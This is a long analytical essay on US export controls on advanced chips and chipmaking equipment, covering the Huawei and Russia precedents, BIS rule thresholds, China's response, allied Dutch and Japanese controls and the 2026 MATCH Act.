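The comparison with Huawei was weakest for Russian weapons production. A phone company needs tens of millions of the newest processors each year, and in 2020 it could get them from only a couple of foundries, which knew who their customer was. An army can build a missile with a modest number of ordinary chips that distributors sell all over the world. Officials could therefore learn little from the Huawei case about how the rule would work against an army. The controls may still have raised Russia's costs and lowered the quality of its weapons, but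 it is hard to separate their effect from those of financial sanctions and battlefield losses.

### From Russia to China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that the controls on Russia showed that technology controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, not just a preventative tool, according to SWP, a German foreign policy institute. Three weeks later BIS issued its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

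This step has the most direct evidence in this history of learning from apparent success. A senior official named the earlier control, said what it had proved, and helped to shape the next one within a month. But he relied on barely seven months of results, too few to show a lasting effect.

The same speech supports a different explanation. Sullivan announced that the United States would no longer settle for a slight lead over its rivals in certain technologies and must keep "as large of a lead as possible". CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) treats this change of aim as the background to the October rules. In the decision rule, the new aim raised B, the benefit of a successful control, so it would have favoured new controls even if nobody had learned anything from Russia. The work had also begun earlier. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022),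 Estevez said the rules came out of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July, and described them as business as usual.

The October rules drew more on the Huawei rule than on the Russia controls. Estevez explained that a company in China could no longer design an advanced chip, have TSMC make it and bring it home. The 2020 rule had placed the same restriction on Huawei. With Russia, BIS had first gathered a coalition and exempted its members, but it acted against China before its allies had agreed to anything. Sullivan cited the Russia case in public although the drafters followed the Huawei case more closely, which is a reason to be cautious about treating speeches as evidence of influence.

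Earlier controls may also have weakened one argument against restricting chip exports, which is that restrictions drive the target to build its own industry. CSIS argues that this had largely happened by the time Biden took office. The order against ZTE had convinced China's leaders that they could not rely on American chips, and they had since spent heavily on domestic production. If China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did, new controls would add little to that effort. CSIS's argument is plausible, but it is dangerous as a general rule because each control makes it easier to claim that the damage is already done.

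### Huawei's recovery

On 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC made the phone's processor, which had a built-in 5G modem, using a 7-nanometre process that American controls were supposed to put out of reach. Early in 2023 Huawei had hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88% fewer than in 2019. It later raised the target to about 40 million, and analysts close to its suppliers expected sales of 60 million in 2024, still only a quarter of the 2019 figure. The company's total revenue recovered much further. Huawei reported about 862 billion yuan for 2024, close to its 2020 peak of 891 billion.

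The foreign direct product rule had cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it did much less to restrict a factory inside China, and the separate controls on SMIC had a loophole. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it promised to refuse equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Almost no equipment fits that description, because factories use most of the same machines for older chips. American suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, many of which BIS approved. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS granted 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, and 113 for sales to Huawei, worth $61 billion.

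SMIC had been working on the process since early 2020 and was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, possibly by July 2021. So in January 2022, when reporters and officials were discussing Huawei's decline, its future supplier SMIC may already have been making the kind of chips that would revive Huawei.

Huawei's recovery changed later decisions but did not lower officials' opinion of the method. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell some chips to Huawei. That December it wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, including one aimed at more than a dozen listed factories. It exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, similar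 to its arrangement for the Russia controls.

The visible failure thus led to more controls of this kind, aimed at the gap in the earlier ones, as the repair explanation predicts. This was not necessarily a mistake. CSIS argued that the Mate 60 Pro showed that the controls had fallen short of their aims, but not necessarily that they were useless. SMIC still lacked the extreme ultraviolet machines that make more advanced chips practical to produce. But officials can say after almost any failure that a control would have worked without its gaps.

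### The dispute over legal reach

In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American-run maker of hard disk drives incorporated in Ireland, $300 million for continuing to sell drives to Huawei after August 2020, when its main competitors had stopped. The rule applied because Seagate coated disks at a factory in Singapore using machines derived from controlled American technology. Seagate could buy those machines freely and sell the drives almost anywhere else without a licence.

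Critics say that the rule has little to do with security. Under the Huawei version, BIS does not consider whether a product is dangerous, so the rule could cover an old laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner. If such goods were a threat, the government could put them on the control list, but it lets companies sell them all over the world. The critics also point to the government's willingness to bargain. In 2025 it suspended a rule extending the Entity List to firms' affiliates in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that national security required the rule.

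International law normally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and by its own citizens. The United States needs a further justification to regulate a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one. This is usually the protective principle, which allows a state to act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. Voetelink (2023) concludes in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that the principle can justify the foreign direct product rules, but that the United States should better substantiate its reasons each time. He also notes that recent versions of the rules met little international criticism.

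The government responds that the buyer can be the threat. A company that helps a hostile army or evades sanctions may benefit from any useful product, and if a rule covered only sensitive goods, the company would have a reason to find substitutes. Estevez denied that the controls were meant to wreck China's economy, saying, "Our actions are purely about national security." Asked whether he weighed the wider damage to the Chinese economy, he said it might be a consideration but security would override it.

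His answer is stronger for the Russian military than for Huawei. American officials first accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, then worried about its 5G networks, and eventually treated its whole chip business as the problem. Each concern may have been genuine, but they changed so much that it is hard to say what Huawei could do to satisfy the officials. Later versions of the rule are easier to defend where they name the product. The controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment cover goods of plausible military importance, so the complaint about laptops and vacuum cleaners does not apply to them.

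Courts are unlikely to settle the matter. A World Trade Organization panel held in 2019 that governments must invoke national security in good faith and may not use it to relabel trade interests. But the United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, so it can leave an unfavourable ruling unresolved by appealing it. American judges tend to defer to the president on security. In 2022 a federal appeals court read the Export Control Reform Act broadly and refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour.

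Companies can also respond by removing American technology from their factories. YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, reportedly had more than 800 people working on this full-time by 2021 and tried to buy parts directly from its American suppliers' foreign subcontractors. Manufacturers outside China have less reason to do this, since most would lose more by giving up American machines than by giving up a few Chinese customers.

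## How the chip controls were tightened and what they achieved

The Huawei rule covered buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had named. In October 2022, BIS also began controlling chips by their performance, which gave manufacturers a published limit they could design around. BIS made three major revisions over the next 27 months.

### October 2022: a limit for all of China

In 2015 the Obama administration had imposed a narrower control, which stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military research centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. But shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university went on building supercomputers with them, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. China also encourages civilian companies to share technology with its armed forces, so American exporters could seldom be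 sure where a chip would end up. BIS gave up trying to separate military from civilian buyers. It required a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in China, and said it would normally refuse one.

The Commerce Department took the first step in late August 2022, when it sent Nvidia and AMD letters restricting exports of their best chips. Critics thought this would backfire. Chinese chip designers had struggled to find customers because Nvidia held about 95% of the country's AI chip sales, by one brokerage's estimate. If Nvidia had to leave, its revenue would go to Chinese competitors, which could spend it on catching up. CSIS agreed with this reasoning but thought the critics had seen only part of the policy. A rule issued that October also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and the components used to build it, so a Chinese designer with plenty of customers would still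 have trouble getting a competitive chip made.

The equipment controls applied to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres and below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to support such factories, even if the goods involved were foreign. CSIS said the United States had previously tried to stay two generations ahead, but was now trying to push some Chinese factories backwards. CSIS also believed that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, but SMIC had already passed the rule's threshold and was selling simple 7-nanometre chips.

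### The threshold arithmetic

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered a chip only if it met two tests. Its processing power had to be at least 4,800, using the formula that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Large AI models train on thousands of linked processors, so BIS used the second test to exclude chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles.

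Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

which is 4% over the limit. Using 8-bit numbers would not change the result, because the chip then performs twice as many operations of half the length. Its link speed of 600 gigabytes a second exactly met the second test.

Nvidia then designed the A800 for China. It kept the A100's processing power but cut the link speed by a third, to 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. How much this slowed training depended on how long the chips spent exchanging data. If a training step takes ten seconds, including two for moving data between chips, the slower link turns those two seconds into three, and the step takes eleven. The system loses about 9% of its speed, much less than the 33% cut in link speed.

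In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, which made the A800 subject to the same restriction as the A100. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) kept the general limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and added a lower limit for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100's density is 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04.

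Without the density test, Nvidia could in principle have cut the A100 in half and sold China twice as many chips. Each half would have had a TPP of only 2,496 but the same performance density as the whole chip.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
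| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 2,496 | Any | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| Quarter of an A100 (hypothetical) | 1,248 | Any | 6.04 | No licence | No licence |

The quarter-sized chip escapes both rules, but a buyer would need four times as many and would have to link them all together.

BIS also created a second tier of slightly weaker chips. An exporter had to notify BIS before sending one to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 still fell outside both tiers if its area was more than 750 square millimetres, because its density was then below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was such a chip.

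### October 2023: subsidiaries, third countries and older machines

The 2023 revision also responded to reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries that it considered likely routes for diversion. For most of these countries, it expected to approve applications unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS also put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List.

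The revised equipment rule extended controls to older lithography machines. Chinese factories could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines, but they could use the previous technology to print one fine pattern in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. Each pass has to line up with the last. The Netherlands had restricted machines with an alignment error of up to 1.5 nanometres, and BIS extended its own limit to 2.4 nanometres. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, this covered a machine two generations older than the one at the Dutch cutoff.

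Rhodium Group read the new rules as a message to chip companies not to design chips for China, because later rules would restrict those too. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, publicly warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia built the H20 anyway. A company can profit from a chip it expects to be barred from selling if it sells enough of them first, and the A800 had been on sale for about a year before the new rules took effect.

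### December 2024: memory and foreign factories

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but a processor also has to wait for data. Suppose that an AI model occupies 60 gigabytes and a processor has to read all of it to produce each word. The high-bandwidth memory on a leading processor delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, so the processor can read the model about 56 times a second. Ordinary memory delivers 25 gigabytes a second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, so a single reading takes 2.4 seconds. This comparison overstates the advantage of high-bandwidth memory, since a computer can use several channels of ordinary memory at once, but it explains why a chip under the TPP limit could still be very useful for running AI models if it had high-bandwidth memory.

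High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E and more advanced versions. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made almost all of the world's supply. Huawei's best AI processors still used memory from Samsung. CSIS suggested that controlling memory might work better than controlling processors.

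The same package closed a gap in the equipment controls. American companies could still supply advanced Chinese factories with machines they could not ship from the United States, as long as they built the machines abroad and no Americans took part in the sale or installation. BIS applied a new version of the foreign direct product rule to such machines. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, including several chipmakers that CSIS linked to Huawei. At SMIC, an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced factory and an older one that could still buy American equipment. In response, another provision required exporters to check whether a customer's building was physically connected to an advanced plant.

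### January 2025: limits for the rest of the world

Smugglers were still getting chips into China. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes as creating a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips.

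The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits. China and other countries under an arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every country in between, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, received an allocation from the Bureau of Industry and Security, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The standard allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 158,000 A100s or 50,000 of the faster H100s. Small orders did not count towards the allocation, and approved data-centre operators could import more.

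The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients that the policy concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under President Trump. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect. Although the firm was wrong about the rule, it may have been right about the motives, since BIS issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026.

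### Repeating what worked or repairing what leaked

What each rule covered helps to show whether officials were repeating a success with new targets or closing a leak for the same buyers.

| Rule | Gap in the earlier controls | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military buyers used shell companies | Limits on chips and equipment for all of China |
| October 2023 | The A800, foreign subsidiaries, older lithography machines | Density test, more than 40 further countries, wider equipment limits |
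| December 2024 | Memory, machines built abroad, unlisted affiliates | High-bandwidth memory, new foreign direct product rules, 140 listings |
| January 2025 | Smuggling and diversion through third countries | Worldwide licensing, country allocations, model weights |

The 2023 revision mostly fixed weaknesses in the earlier controls. BIS acknowledged that it had learned of other chips that were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) listed closing loopholes as one of the aims. BIS also dropped the link-speed test instead of adjusting it. These changes show that it learned from failure, but only about tactics. China remained the target. BIS extended the controls to 40 more countries, but it expected to approve most sales there and to refuse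 sales to Chinese-owned companies.

The December 2024 controls are better evidence that officials were repeating an earlier policy. CSIS writes that BIS singled out 16 companies for the strictest treatment to reproduce the "Huawei effect", meaning to make them commercial outcasts. This was more than a year after Huawei had returned to the market with a Chinese-made processor. If CSIS is right about the motive, officials were still trying to reproduce the early harm to Huawei after its recovery had become public. But the phrase is CSIS's, and BIS may also have been closing an obvious gap in the controls, since several of the 16 companies belonged to the network that supplied Huawei.

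The memory control combined the two motives. It closed a gap in the old limits, which did not account for the importance of memory. BIS also chose a product with very few suppliers, as it had with chips and equipment in 2022.

The Diffusion Rule is the hardest measure to explain solely as a repair of earlier controls. Smuggling might justify closer checks on buyers in transit countries, but it does not explain a limit on the total computing power Poland could import. The rule also applied an existing licensing system to a new kind of good, model weights. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule as building on a long series of earlier restrictions, and it would have been very difficult to write without them. Because the country groups and the TPP formula already existed, BIS could express a national quota in units exporters already calculated.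 In the decision rule, the earlier controls had lowered F, even though news about leaks gave little reason to raise p.

### What happened to Chinese chip production

SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up about 10% from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to a November 2026 article in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chips that the controls deliberately did not restrict, so it gives almost no information about advanced production. It also counts wafers entering production rather than working chips.

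Yield, the share of chips that work, matters most for large chips. Rhodium Group compares two chips that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process. One wafer holds about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors but only 66 A100s. If a wafer has 20 defects and each ruins one chip, the yield is 97% for the A13 and 70% for the A100.

These defect counts are invented, and the gap between the two chips' yields grows as a process gets worse. If defects land at random, some chips get more than one, and the share with none is about e^(−d/n), where d is the number of defects and n the number of chips on the wafer. With 100 defects, the yield would be 85% for the phone processor and only 22% for the A100. Real yields would be higher, because manufacturers can rescue some large chips by switching off the faulty parts. Even so, a factory could supply a successful phone while struggling to make AI processors, so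 Huawei's recovery in phones is a poor guide to China's output of AI chips.

Multi-patterning adds passes through the machine and so adds chances for error, but it can work for mass production. TSMC used it without any extreme ultraviolet machines to make processors for more than 116 million iPhones sold in 2019. Critics of the 2022 rule argue that a 14-nanometre limit was bound to be circumvented, because any competent factory could get past it with older equipment. Chinese companies are also trying to build large processors by making smaller pieces, which have better yields, and joining them.

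To measure the effect of the equipment controls, researchers would need several years of data on SMIC's output and yields of advanced chips, and an estimate of what both would have been with unrestricted equipment. Before the rules took effect, Chinese factories bought far more machines than they needed, so output could have kept rising in the first years on stockpiled equipment even if the controls were going to limit it later.

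### Computing power and AI models

Chinese companies can obtain computing power by buying domestic chips, using foreign chips they bought before a control took effect, importing permitted or smuggled ones, or renting time in foreign data centres. A count of domestic chips would cover only the first of these sources.

Companies' buying plans are indirect evidence of how Chinese chips compare with American ones. Global Times reported that a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips had forced some Chinese companies to revise their plans for running AI models on the H200. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many of those tasks and that the halt would speed up the switch to them. But the companies had planned to use an older American chip, presumably because they still preferred its performance, software or price to those of the domestic alternatives.

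Another analyst in the same article, Xiang Ligang, said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. A state-run newspaper has little reason to exaggerate either problem. The article also cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the gap widens, it will be difficult to separate the effect of chip access from that of the limits on distillation. American companies have also been spending more on data centres, which could widen the gap even without export controls.

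The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip, like the A800, to stay below the 2022 limit on link speed, so DeepSeek's success is evidence that the 2022 rule had a serious gap. Many people took the models as proof that the controls had failed, but they are much weaker evidence about what Chinese laboratories could have done if BIS had written the 2023 rule a year earlier.

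The most systematic study of how Chinese developers responded is by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that another developer makes to use or change it. Around major American policy events, language-model projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 forks per project per week, or roughly one extra fork every seven weeks. Those associated with the United States gained 0.012, or roughly one extra fork every year and a half. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted computing power. After the 2022 rule, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as model compression.

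American developers are an imperfect comparison group. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and set off a rush into language models in both countries, but China had more catching up to do. The Chinese government had also been promoting open-source software for years. Because the study compares absolute increases, Chinese projects would show a larger rise if they were already growing faster. Developers in a third country with a young AI industry and free access to American chips would make a better comparison. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and forks measure interest in open models rather than their capability.

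### What the controls cost American companies

The clearest loss on record is a charge of several billion dollars that Nvidia took on unsold H20 chips and related stock after the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The charge covers goods that Nvidia no longer expected to sell. It leaves out the profit lost on future sales, and it does not subtract what Nvidia earned by using the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a lost sale in China may cost Nvidia little, but a maker of chipmaking equipment with no other buyers waiting is worse off.

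Companies could later spend less on research if they lose revenue, but comparing spending before and after 2022 would not show this. In August 2022 President Biden signed a law providing $52.7 billion for American semiconductor research, manufacturing and training, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, an article in the American Journal of International Law. Demand for AI then greatly increased Nvidia's revenue. Both could have raised research spending even if the controls kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. The best comparison would be between American companies that relied heavily on Chinese customers and similar companies that did not.

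The controls may reduce American companies' sales outside China. Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule feared that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts from their products to avoid the paperwork. One commenter pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to report each year on how its controls affect American scientific and technological leadership. Another asked for fuller licensing data, including data on pending applications. BIS replied that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential. Outside researchers therefore have to work from company accounts and trade figures.

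### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point out that the best-known Chinese successes relied on gaps in the rules. DeepSeek used chips that BIS later banned, Huawei's AI processors used Korean memory, and SMIC used foreign lithography machines. Each revision removed more of these inputs. Companies in China still wanted the H200 in 2026, and Chinese analysts still described lithography as an obstacle. On this view, the controls delayed China most where BIS enforced them most strictly, and the gaps are a reason to improve the rules.

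Critics reply that Nvidia's dominance in China was the best barrier to Chinese competitors. Programmers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's software, and leaving it meant solving many difficult problems again. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to do that work, and gave Huawei and Cambricon customers they could not have won otherwise. Programmers have since adapted vLLM, a popular program for running AI models, to Huawei's chips, and it supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Open models let many companies share this work. Even if the controls caused a delay, critics can argue that the United States gave up a lasting commercial advantage for a temporary military one.

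Both sides can be right, because controls can increase China's domestic chip production while reducing its total computing power. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that without controls China would have 100 units of computing power, 95 from foreign chips and 5 from domestic ones. With controls, it has 20 from foreign chips and 30 from domestic ones. Domestic production is six times what it would have been, but total computing power is half as large. Domestic chips would have to supply 80 units to make up the loss. A rising market share for Huawei is therefore not enough to show whether the controls have worked.

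The dispute is about whether Chinese factories can meet the demand that the controls have shifted to them. CSIS argued in 2022 that a ban on chip sales alone would help Chinese designers, so the policy depended on the equipment controls to stop them from getting enough chips made. The yields of China's large AI processors would show whether the equipment controls are doing this, as would annual estimates of the country's total usable computing power, including what its companies rent abroad.

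Neither figure would prove that the controls caused substitution, because China had been trying to replace American technology since at least the ZTE case in 2018. To test for causation, researchers could compare products that the United States restricted with similar unrestricted ones. If Chinese suppliers gained market share equally fast in equipment for older chips, industrial policy would be the more likely cause. High-bandwidth memory may be the best test, because BIS restricted it on a known date, when Chinese companies could not yet make it well. If the control works, production of Chinese AI processors should stall once the stockpiled memory runs out. If Chinese companies replace the lost supply sooner than the industry expected in 2024, the critics will have a much stronger case.

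## How controls spread to American allies

American companies make many of the machines used in chip factories, but a Chinese buyer that cannot order one from the United States may be able to order it from Japan or the Netherlands. The effectiveness of the American controls of October 2022 therefore depended on governments that had not yet agreed to them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls within a year, but both then sold China more equipment than before.

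### Why one country's control is not enough

Casey gives two reasons for coordinating export controls: it prevents buyers from simply turning to another supplier, and it prevents exporters from losing customers to foreign rivals. In the decision rule, backfill by other suppliers lowers p, the chance of a lasting effect, and lost customers raise C, the running cost.

How many partners a government needs depends on the product. A factory needs every kind of machine on its production line, so a country that is the only source of one kind can act alone. The Netherlands is the only source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The United States often cannot act alone, because Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete with American toolmakers.

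Soon after the October 2022 rules, an American official said the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists can take up to three years, even when no member objects, so the United States looked for a smaller deal.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

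In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. Both allies announced their plans in March. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September. Neither country named China as the target in its rules.

Chinese companies had months to stockpile equipment before the announced controls took effect. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The Dutch government also licensed ASML to ship some restricted machines until the end of the year.

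Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan would leave three gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories, neither country would restrict sales to named companies as the Entity List does, and neither would specifically control supplies for China's own makers of chip equipment. CSIS adds that Japan did not plan to refuse licences by default, as the United States generally does for advanced chips.

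The Dutch government widened its export rules in September 2024 to cover two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i. BIS had already claimed authority over some sales of these machines when it raised its limit on alignment error in October 2023. After the Dutch change, ASML applied for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands had moved closer to American policy, but it had also taken back licensing decisions about its largest technology company. In April 2025 it extended its rules to some measuring and inspection equipment.

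### What allied law allows

Allied governments have fewer legal tools than the United States, but enough to control chipmaking equipment. Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation lets each member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023, and Germany has the same power. Japan relied on its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

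| Government | Can it control goods outside the international lists? | Can it restrict named buyers? | Can it stop its citizens from helping Chinese chip factories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through the Entity List | Yes, since October 2022 |
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes, under Article 9 | Only through sanctions | Not under export control law |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, but only over weapons of mass destruction or some military uses | Not under export control law |
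| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Sometimes, under a law protecting industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Yes, under separate rules on work with China's chip industry |

None of these allies has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and a dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how companies can avoid export controls without one. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply. CSIS, citing a World Bank analysis, notes that this was legal but defeated much of the control's purpose.

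CSIS also found that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name. Taiwan has since done so, putting Huawei and SMIC on its own list in June 2025. This suggests that political will had mattered at least as much as legal power.

### Why each government acted

The American chip controls were less than four months old in January 2023, so Dutch and Japanese officials could not have learned much from their results. The officials had seen Huawei's decline and had worked with BIS on the controls against Russia, which may have made a second joint effort easier. But there is no public evidence that either experience persuaded them to adopt chip controls.

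Imitation is also a poor explanation, because a government imitating the United States would probably have copied more of its policy. Both governments chose their own lists of equipment and left out most of the other American restrictions, although the law gave them little choice about some of these omissions.

The Dutch and Japanese governments had a reason to hold back from controls, since ASML and Tokyo Electron both had large sales in China. Competition for those customers may also explain why the two governments moved together. ASML's main competitor in the older kind of advanced lithography is Nikon, a Japanese company, so each government had less reason to fear losing sales to the other country if both introduced controls.

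The remaining explanations are American pressure and the allies' own concerns about China. The Dutch government said it was acting for public security, but Article 9 more or less required it to say so, so the statement is weak evidence of its motives. The United States clearly wanted the controls and could have tried to impose them on ASML through the foreign direct product rule. Because the governments kept their understanding secret, outsiders cannot establish whether American negotiators threatened to do this. Coercion is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the 2023 rules. China pressed the other way, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that going along with the United States would have consequences.

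The United States pressured South Korea more openly. Its December 2024 rules restricted some South Korean sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China, and South Korea could hope for an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China, which gave the South Korean government a reason to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

Taiwan's controls are easier to explain without diffusion, because Taiwan faces a military threat from China and already limited its chip companies' work there. Germany had the same legal power as the Netherlands in 2023 but did not use it to match the Dutch equipment controls. German companies supply lenses and lasers for ASML's machines, so Dutch licensing already covered the most sensitive products containing these parts.

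### The same numbers for quantum computers

Several governments, acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, also introduced nearly identical controls on quantum computers. Spain introduced its controls in May 2023, and France, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States followed in 2024. Many of the new national lists also covered cooling equipment for quantum computers and technology for the next generation of transistors.

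The quantum controls depend on how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, a machine has and how often an operation on a pair of them goes wrong. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 of these operations. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is one error in 1,000, and it continues to rise with the number of qubits.

The governments must have started from a common text, since they would hardly have arrived at the same steps separately. CSIS describes an informal practice called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members align controls that the full group cannot agree on. The wording and dates of the rules do not show who wrote the text or whether anyone applied pressure. The United States published its rule after Spain, France and Britain, but it may have helped draft the limits earlier.

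The spread of controls on quantum computers is best described as agreement among specialists who already met regularly. Countries are unlikely to have learned from the controls' results, because there was hardly any trade in such powerful quantum computers to observe. The United States also added an incentive in September 2024, when it exempted many exports to countries with equivalent controls, as it had done with the Russia controls.

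### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would replace this kind of encouragement with a deadline. Allies would have 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products.

The bill would ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type below extreme ultraviolet. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that it also names five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The restrictions would apply to all their factories and affiliates, including any they set up later. Supporters want to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older factory and moving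 it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

The most contentious provision concerns maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. Lithography machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a ban on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, could reduce output from machines that China has already bought.

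By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the ban on servicing restricted machines, so that companies would need American permission instead.

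The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). China accounts for about 20% of the company's expected revenue in 2026. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, discussed the bill in Beijing that week and said that the Netherlands decides its own export controls (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China*).

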